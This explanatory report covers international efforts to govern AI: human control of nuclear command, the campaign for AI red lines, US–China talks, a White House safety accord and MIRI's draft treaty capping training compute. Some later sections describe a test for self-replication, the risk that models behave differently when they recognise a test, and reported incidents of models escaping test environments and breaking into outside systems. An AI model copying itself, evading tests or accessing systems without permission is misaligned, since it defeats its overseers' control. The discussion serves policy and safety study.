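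Better software might have recognised the sunlight and never raised the alarm, so Petrov's case supports using AI to interpret sensor data about as well as it supports having a human judge the warnings. But Petrov was sceptical partly because the system was new and crude. An officer whose software had been right for ten years would have less reason to doubt a false alarm.

### What each government has promised

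The main commitments use similar phrases but apply to different parts of the chain.

| Commitment | Key wording | Links it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Advice, decision and launch; probably warning |
| United States and China, November 2024 | Human control over "the decision" | Decision |
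| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions | Launch |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | "Human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems | All |
| Russia's report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" | Unclear |

The 2022 statement, which the three governments submitted to that year's NPT review conference, is the most useful of the national pledges because it covers "informing" a decision, which surely includes warning of incoming missiles before a decision to retaliate. But the statement doesn't define "critical", and "involvement" could mean as little as an officer reading out a computer's output.

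Washington then tried to get other countries to adopt this position. In May 2024 a State Department official said the United States would welcome the same pledge from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. The document from the Seoul summit on military AI repeated the 2022 wording in September 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. China did not endorse that document, but two months later it agreed to the shorter sentence, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It may have objected to other parts of the Seoul text, so this doesn't establish that China wants to leave the steps before that decision open to AI.

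Section 1638 is law, but it is a statement of policy and uses the word "should". It also covers only the steps after the president has decided, so it protects against a machine that launches without orders but does little about one that misleads the president. A 2023 bill would have barred federal funding for any AI system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it never became law.

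The Trump administration has kept the principle of human control. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, it promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The promise matters because a month later President Trump rescinded a Biden memorandum whose accompanying framework, the 2024 White House framework on AI in national security, contained its own nuclear rule.

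India and Pakistan have also backed human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons. In a November 2025 white paper, China called for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. That is broader than its statement with Biden but does not specifically cover warning or advice.

### The General Assembly's resolution

Mexico proposed the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution "demands" human control and oversight of the whole command system until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell other states voluntarily how they put this into practice. The Assembly adopted the non-binding resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118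 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

France, Britain and the United States voted against the resolution, though they had made much the same promise in 2022. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered after the earlier committee vote, the French delegate repeated that pledge on behalf of all three and said the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. This objection is partly fair, because the resolution mentions benefits mainly for disarmament and reducing nuclear risk, whereas AI might also help a warning centre to dismiss a false alarm like the one in 1983. But the resolution doesn't forbid that use, and requires only that people oversee it.

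Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear powers mainly wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. That seems the likelier explanation, since these governments had already accepted the principle. Russia argued that the Assembly should not discuss the subject until the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan thought the resolution ignored risks outside command systems and differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems and what they disclose.

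### Russia and the 2026 review conference

In May 2026, the NPT's members came close to agreeing on wording about human control. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that a draft outcome for their review conference called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons. On 21 May, the day before the conference ended, its president circulated a new version that replaced this with a general mention of discussions on the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies.

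*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) says that the human-control proposals had unusually broad support and that Russia called the reference unnecessary. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) says that Russia alone opposed the language in earlier drafts. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the conference's collapse largely to a paragraph about Iran, so even if Russia had accepted the human-control wording, there would have been no agreed document to include it in.

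Russia doesn't openly reject human control. Its report to the conference called the human role in nuclear weapons an "immutable constant", under strict oversight by the country's top military and political leaders. But in a 2024 comment to the UN on military AI, Russia opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. The objection has some merit, but "decisive role" has no definition either, and Russia can interpret its own phrase as it likes.

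Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip. The evidence supports this better for Russia than for the others, because the United States repeated its pledge in the same month and France's report referred to the 2022 commitment.

Later meetings added little. In July the Arms Control Association found no active discussions between the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice. At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed countries had boycotted the conference.

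### Why this line was easier to accept

A leader who promises to make the nuclear decision personally gives up almost nothing, because few leaders would want to hand that power to a general, let alone a program. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the 2024 statement did not arise from concern that either country was about to hand control to AI, The Edge Singapore reported. The pledge resembles the ban on blinding lasers, in which armies also gave up little. An army that accepted a ban on drones that pick their own targets would give up something valuable.

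Decisions to launch nuclear weapons are also rare. No leader has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, whereas an army may attack hundreds of targets in a day and would be slowed down if a person had to study each one. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can retaliate hours or days later, so it gains little from having a machine decide in seconds. A mistaken launch would probably provoke retaliation.

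This reasoning is weaker for a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack cut off the leadership. Perimeter reportedly kept a small crew involved, but it shows that a government can see a use for automation even close to the launch.

The earlier steps are harder to agree on because AI offers an advantage there. Faster analysis gives a leader more time to think, and a government that refuses it may worry about missing an attack. The United States, Britain and France defended those benefits when they voted against the resolution, even though their own pledge covers "informing" the decision.

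### Why nobody can inspect it

Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a person or a computer makes launch decisions. A foreign inspector would need access to the software and procedures that authenticate launch orders. A nuclear-armed state would be very reluctant to show these to a rival, because they could help an enemy block or forge an order. Even a full inspection could be out of date the next day if a software update changed the system. The host could also show the inspector two officers at a desk without revealing how often they overrule the computer.

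Published information fills little of this gap. A survey by Lora Saalman of SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, found that China and India have released limited official information on their nuclear command systems, while the United States has historically published a great deal, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *E-newsletter of the European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks* (2026).

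Kimball proposes more specific rules. AI used for early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority, and militaries would not use AI to choose nuclear targets. Governments would also report regularly to a standing group of experts on the AI in their command systems and what they have done to reduce its risks. The physical separation would guard against a program that launches by itself. It would not have helped in 1983, when a false warning could already reach the leadership only through a person.

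A rule for the warning link could require two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radar, to detect an attack before anyone tells a leader that one is under way. This would delay the warning, because radar detects a distant missile later than a satellite does. A government could announce such a rule without revealing any code. Other governments would have to trust the announcement, but the government making it would have some reason to be truthful, because a rival that fears an accidental launch is likely to keep its own missiles on higher alert.

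## The call for AI red lines and what governments had agreed by December 2026

Human control over nuclear launch is also the first example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (CeSIA and The Future Society, 2025), a public appeal launched on 22 September 2025 as world leaders gathered at the UN in New York. Two non-profits, CeSIA (the French Center for AI Safety) and The Future Society, run the campaign. They want governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, and they want the lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

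More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed the call, up from about 200 people and 50 organisations at its launch. The signatories include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award, such as the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and 11 former heads of state and ministers, such as Mary Robinson of Ireland. Several Chinese academics signed, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, also signed, but their employers did not. Z.ai, a Chinese developer of large language models, signed as an organisation. The idea therefore has some support in both leading AI countries, but hardly anyone on the list speaks for a government.

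### Ten example prohibitions

The campaign defines a red line as a limit that holds "under any circumstances". It gives ten examples but endorses none, because it wants scientists and diplomats to settle the definitions. The first six in the table concern how people use AI, and the last four concern what the AI itself can do.

| Example line | Closest existing commitment | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
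| AI with authority over nuclear launch or critical command decisions | US–China statement of 2024 | Covers only the decision to use the weapons |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Geneva draft text of September 2026 | Legal force |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | UNESCO recommendation of 2021, adopted by all 193 members | Legal force; the EU bans some social scoring |
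| AI that passes itself off as human | Council of Europe convention, which asks for notice where appropriate | Not yet in force |
| Child abuse material and hidden manipulation of children | EU ban on generating the material | A common rule outside the EU |
| Mass manipulation by AI more persuasive than human experts | EU ban on manipulative techniques | Applies only if significant harm occurs or is likely |
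| Uncontrolled release of AI that can attack critical infrastructure | None between governments; six US companies have made a related promise | Legal force, and a threshold |
| AI that helps to develop weapons of mass destruction | Biological and chemical weapons conventions | Any specific rule for AI models |
| AI that can copy or improve itself without authorisation | None between governments | Everything |
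| AI that people cannot shut down at once | EU duty to make high-risk systems stoppable | Starts in December 2027 |

The campaign somewhat overstates how much states have already accepted. It describes the nuclear red line as "already agreed upon by the US and China", but the campaign's version also covers command decisions that the two presidents did not mention. It also says the Council of Europe convention already binds its signatories, but the convention does not.

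Existing commitments are weakest for the last four red lines. These are also the hardest to write, because they depend on what a model can do. While a police force knows whether it is running a social scoring scheme, a company may not know what its model can do until someone tests it.

### Writing a rule against self-replication

A model that can copy itself is dangerous mainly because a copy on someone else's server could keep running after the developer switched off the original. The idea of prohibiting self-replication goes back at least to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing. The Global Call's version would prohibit developing or deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

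Nearly every part of that wording would cause trouble in a treaty. Cloud software routinely starts extra copies of a model when more users log on, and nobody approves each copy. The wording also doesn't specify whose authorisation counts, so a criminal could give a stolen model explicit human authorisation to copy itself. "Significantly" is hard to define too. A 2% efficiency gain from a model rewriting its own training code sounds trivial, but fifty such gains in a row would make the code about 2.7 times as efficient.

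A narrower rule could prohibit companies from releasing any model that can set up a working copy of itself on a computer outside the company's control. Testers would check this by putting the model in a sealed imitation of the internet, giving it a little money and telling it to copy itself. The model would have to obtain its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), rent a server, start the copy there and keep it running for a day. If it produced even one working copy in 300 attempts, the company could not release it.

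If a model fails all 300 attempts, testers can be about 95% confident that its true success rate is below 1%. But a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average would still pass this test about three times in four, and anyone who let it try 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one copy. To rule out a success rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 30,000 attempts, all of them failures.

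The overall score would also give little warning. If the model had an even chance at each of the four steps, and the steps were independent, it would succeed about 6% of the time. If a modest upgrade raised its chance at each step to 80%, it would succeed about 41% of the time. Testers should therefore record how far the model gets on each attempt. They should also start testing during training, because if they find that a finished model is a system the ban covers, the company has already broken the ban by developing it.

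The first step, obtaining the weights, depends as much on the company's security as on the model. If the company has published the weights, the model only has to download them. A model with published weights could therefore cross the red line when an equally capable model with secret weights would not. That distinction is defensible, because the published model is easier to copy, but it could turn a rule about self-replication into a ban on publishing the weights of capable models, which far fewer governments and companies would support.

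Another difficulty is that the test measures whether a model can copy itself when told to. A model that would copy itself only when ordered to would cross the line, as would one that tries to escape whenever it can. Testers could instead give the model ordinary work and watch whether it copies itself unprompted, but a model that recognises the test might behave differently. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in September that agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, could become "better at finding loopholes or hiding their activity" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

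It also matters who runs the test. The developer knows its model best but wants to sell it. Government testers may want their country's companies to win, and foreign inspectors would need access to some of the most valuable files in the world. As a compromise, the company could run the test while a government institute repeats a random sample of the attempts and shares the results with other parties.

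The test itself could be dangerous. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. If a model could reach the real internet from the imitation one, the test could cause the escape that the rule is meant to prevent, so the treaty would also need a standard for the test environment.

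A company whose model crosses a red line might have to keep it off the market, secure the weights and tell the regulator. It is harder to decide whether the company could release the model after adding safeguards. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading companies promised to set thresholds at which risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". The campaign cites this as a precedent, but its own definition of a red line allows no such exception. OpenAI's safety framework comes closer to a red line for the most dangerous cyber capabilities. The company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, although it defines the threshold itself and can change it.

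### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 ended with an agreement on AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House described a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's state news agency, Xinhua, announced the same dialogue and channel in *Urgent* (2026), but called the technology "artificial intelligence" throughout.

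For now the two terms probably mean the same thing, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But most researchers use it for AI far more capable than the best humans, so if the dialogue ever produced a binding rule on "SI", a government could try to avoid it by arguing that its current models did not qualify.

It is also unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. If an AI agent broke into a foreign military network without orders, the victim would probably take this for a deliberate attack, and an early call could prevent retaliation. The victim would still have to decide whether to believe the call, since a government that had ordered the attack would also have a strong reason to blame an agent.

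The channel is for communication and prohibits nothing. At the September meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

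On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The best account of the outcome is *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report on a television interview Bessent gave the next day.

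Bessent described the agreement in several ways that mean different things. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved. The broadest version would bar a drone from choosing which tank to attack on its own, although the Pentagon's own directive allows this with senior approval. Under the narrowest, thousands of drones could pick their own targets once a general had approved an invasion.

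The narrow version is much more likely. In Geneva that same week, the United States was resisting a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments would give up about as little by promising not to let a machine start a war as by promising not to let one launch nuclear missiles.

Neither government appears to have published an agreed text, so the evidence for the pledge is Bessent's account. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for keeping AI under human control, which is consistent with the pledge but doesn't confirm its terms. It is unclear whether the two sides exchanged testing methods, as Bessent had expected, or whether the incident channel is working yet.

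Earlier talks suggest that the choice of officials will matter. When the US and China discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the US sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Diplomats can agree that self-replicating AI is dangerous, but the two sides would need engineers to settle how to test for it. Export controls also complicate the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

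### The accord of 29 September

Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. No Chinese company took part.

The accord is for companies that train and deploy the most capable models and, according to Mascellino, has four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly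 to develop safety standards.

The closest thing to a red line is a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This responds directly to the summer's incidents, but whether an action is "unintended" depends on what the company intended. A model that attacked a power station on its operator's instructions would not clearly violate the promise.

The accord creates no legal requirements. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and "almost like a constitution", and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. He did not name any members. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Huang has since resigned from Nvidia, and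 his successor is under no obligation to honour his signature.

That criticism is mostly right, but outside auditors and board committees are part of what a red line would need. If an auditor found that a model could copy itself onto outside servers, the board committee would have to make sure the company fixed the problem, but only if the company agreed that it was one. The accord sets no threshold for deciding that. It acknowledges that governments might later turn its measures into law, and a legislature that did so could add thresholds and require auditors to report to a regulator.

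### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI that include many more countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts from all regions, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, academics and campaigners. Under resolution 79/325, both deal only with non-military AI, and the panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel can assess the evidence on self-replication, but it cannot ban anything, and nuclear command and autonomous weapons are outside its remit.

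The panel's preliminary report of 1 July 2026 said that governments need evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). This problem affects any red line. The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). The red lines campaign had hoped it would produce an outcome document listing clear and verifiable lines. The Dialogue could have discussed such a list, but it has no power to make one binding. By November, new co-chairs were preparing a second Dialogue (Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

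The campaign also wanted the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to publish a brief on red lines. The panel's first brief, on 21 September, instead covered an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel found that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control more capable agents.

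A future brief could propose a test and a threshold for one behaviour. This would probably be the panel's most useful contribution to a red line, but it would come close to prescribing policy. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, both signed the call for red lines. A government that disliked a proposed threshold could cite their signatures to dismiss it as campaigning, however good the science was.

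### How far governments are from the request

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, no agreement came close to what the campaign had asked for. The campaign had also outlined a more modest route, in which a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations by the end of the year or a group of willing states would launch them. By mid-2026 the organisers had talked to diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops. They report that the same six areas of risk, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and child safety, came up independently at every workshop. This is encouraging but weak evidence of consensus, because people who attend a workshop on red lines probably already accept much of the case for them.

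Singapore has come closest to the modest route. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made the proposal in September 2026. A framework convention normally sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements, so states could join before anyone had settled how to test for self-replication.

Balakrishnan also said that anyone who claims absolute control of an AI's "kill switch" is "fooling you" (IANS, *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks*, 2026). If he is right, no developer could honestly certify compliance with the red line against AI that people cannot shut down at once. That red line would need a measurable standard too, such as shutting down every copy on the developer's own servers within a minute.

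### Red lines as a first agreement

The Global Call presents red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Two rival states can both want to prevent an AI-designed epidemic while they disagree about almost everything else. Red lines are much less demanding than proposals to cap computing power or delay development, because companies could go on building and selling better models. Balakrishnan, who opposes a halt, compares AI to a fast car that needs brakes, seat belts and rules of the road. A first agreement would also give governments practice in writing tests and sharing results, which they would need for a more ambitious one.

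The risk is that states would agree only to red lines they never wanted to cross. Self-replication may be one of these, since few customers want a model that copies itself onto other people's computers without permission. An agreement on it is therefore more likely, and would still be useful because companies could build the ability by accident as their models improve. Many governments, however, want AI systems that can carry out cyber attacks. The campaign's example would prohibit only the "uncontrolled release" of such systems, so a military could accept it if it kept its own under control.

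Critics can fairly call the example lines too vague, as the one on self-replication shows. The campaign answers that experts and diplomats would define them later, which is reasonable for an opening appeal but hard to reconcile with a demand for operational lines within about fifteen months. States spent 2024 to 2026 drafting a non-binding text on autonomous weapons and were still arguing about what "predictable" meant in the final week. A vague line could also do harm, because a government could claim to comply while its companies carried on as before.

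To enforce the red lines, the campaign proposes a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and an international inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. None of this exists for AI, and some rules would be easier to enforce than others. Once a company releases a model, other governments can run the replication test themselves instead of trusting someone else's report, but they can't test a model that a company keeps for its own use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still under evaluation, so a rule that applied only on release could have missed them. The red lines that outsiders can check may therefore not be the ones that would prevent the worst accidents.

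The main objection in Washington is that red lines would hold back only one side. A limit on what models can do affects whichever country reaches it first, and Bessent thinks the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. If an American company had to withhold a model for six months, a Chinese rival could use the time to catch up, and Washington would have to trust Beijing to stop at the same point. Breaches might also be easier to discover in the United States, where employees and journalists can expose them more freely.

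How much this matters depends on how far the line would set back the leader. A company that had to stop its model from copying itself would lose some time on testing and security but could still sell the model for almost every other purpose, so its rival would gain little. A limit on models finding software flaws would be a much bigger setback, because the same skill helps defenders repair their own systems. The United States could also make its commitment lapse if independent tests showed that a Chinese company had released a model that crossed the line. China would presumably want the same condition, and the two countries would then need to agree on who ran the tests.

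## Treaty proposals to stop or slow the most capable AI

Some researchers want a treaty to go beyond red lines and limit how capable AI can become, because they doubt that anyone could control an AI far more capable than people. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects such an AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft treaty and a commentary on each article. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely, which could take decades.

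An earlier paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), combined principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties in a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development. A version of the MIRI text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The treaty's drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for a halt does not yet exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

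### The ban and the two governments in charge

Article I bars each party from developing or deploying superintelligence "by any means", and from activities that "materially advance" towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so the later articles regulate things that officials can count, such as computing operations and chips. Article II also requires the parties to assume that any developer who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, even if the developer is a hospital group training a diagnostic model.

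Article III would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. Others could join later, and the council would decide by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would run the system, subject to a veto by either the United States or China. The director-general could change a limit at once if delay would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the whole council approved it.

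The consensus rule would work differently here than in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Strict limits would already apply and an objection would keep them in place, so neither government could loosen them alone. But either government could also block tighter limits.

### Three limits on training

The draft's main limits apply to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common estimate is C = 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹²), or about 10²⁴ operations.

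That is the draft's highest limit. Article IV sets the limits on training, and Article V adds a limit on chips, measured against Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Training an older model further | Above 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Any other training | Above 10²² operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
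| Any other training | Up to 10²² operations | Free |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the top limit below the amount of computation developers were already using. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, a precedent from arms control, required navies to scrap dozens of large ships. Developers have published the weights of many existing AI models, so nobody could stop people from using those models, but the separate limit of 10²³ would stop people from substantially improving them.

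A developer that wanted to train a model in the middle band would first have to report its code, its data and the number of operations it expected to use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the code could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also permit larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

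This is a lot to ask of a company. The inspectors are not allowed to remove storage devices or data, but an expert who reads a rival's training code can still remember a good idea.

### Chips and researchers

Governments would struggle to enforce limits on operations without knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party would have to gather every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips, with locations and serial numbers where available. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit on clusters would affect very few hobbyists.

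Article VI extends the monitoring to chip factories and would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. The small number of companies involved makes this more practical. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Under Article VII, inspectors would check what the chips in declared facilities were doing, and owners would have to switch off any that inspectors could not check.

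Articles VIII and IX restrict research on subjects including better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring, but parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Each government would set penalties, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that such monitoring is conceivable.

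These are the most intrusive parts of the draft. A lecturer could break the law by explaining a more efficient training method, and the students would still know the method afterwards. The closest American precedent is the rule that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it. Its constitutionality is unsettled, because in 1979 the government dropped a case against a magazine that wanted to describe how a hydrogen bomb works.

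### Breaches, withdrawal and outsiders

Article XI provides a way to resolve disputes, so that parties have less need for "protective actions" under Article XII. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, parties could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence. Gathering the chips in known places would also make it easier for other parties to disable them, and the technical body could require devices that let the Executive Council switch the chips off remotely.

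Several of the draft's provisions guard against a state joining, building up its chip industry and then withdrawing. Parties could normally sell chips to each other, but the council would have to approve every sale of chip-making equipment by consensus, after an assessment of whether the buyer might withdraw. The council could also limit yearly chip production to prevent states from stockpiling chips for use after withdrawal. A state that left would find it very hard to buy more chips, since the draft presumes that parties will refuse to sell them to non-members. The states that left the mine ban treaty faced no comparable penalty.

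Non-members could still rent computing power from monitored data centres abroad, unless the parties later decided to stop that too. Taiwan could declare itself bound without joining, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A non-member with its own chips would be a harder case. It would have no duties under the treaty, but Article I requires parties to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to stop superintelligence there as well.

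### How a fixed cap ages

A cap on operations weakens as developers learn to get the same result with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues assumed that the number needed for a given result falls to a third each year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that it falls to about a sixth. The table applies both rates to a result that initially takes 10²⁴ operations. The last column uses MIRI's estimate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster anyone could own without monitoring, need about 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations.

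| Years later | Operations needed at threefold | Operations needed at sixfold | Time on 16 H100s at sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 20 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

At the sixfold rate, someone could legally achieve in the third year, without telling anyone, what had once required the largest run the treaty allowed. The proposed cap has already weakened in the same way. In November 2026, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve roughly what 6 × 10²⁴ achieved when MIRI published the draft. OpenAI used fewer operations than that, 5 × 10²⁴, to train gpt-oss-120B, a model the draft's limit would have ruled out.

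These figures assume that research carries on as usual. Under the treaty, the research ban and the reduced computing power for experiments would slow research, so the real rate should be lower. But the cap then depends on the research ban, the part of the treaty that inspectors would find hardest to check.

Recent evidence from Anthropic also counts against relying on compute alone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had once described 10²⁶ as a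 starting point for deciding which models to regulate. Since June it has recommended 10²⁵, which it expects would affect its own models more than most. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, a threshold ten times lower stays useful for only about fifteen months longer.

### What a cap on capability would need

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit training compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can estimate the number of training operations in advance and stop before reaching the limit. If the developer has to test the finished model to find out whether it is legal, a dangerous model may already exist by then.

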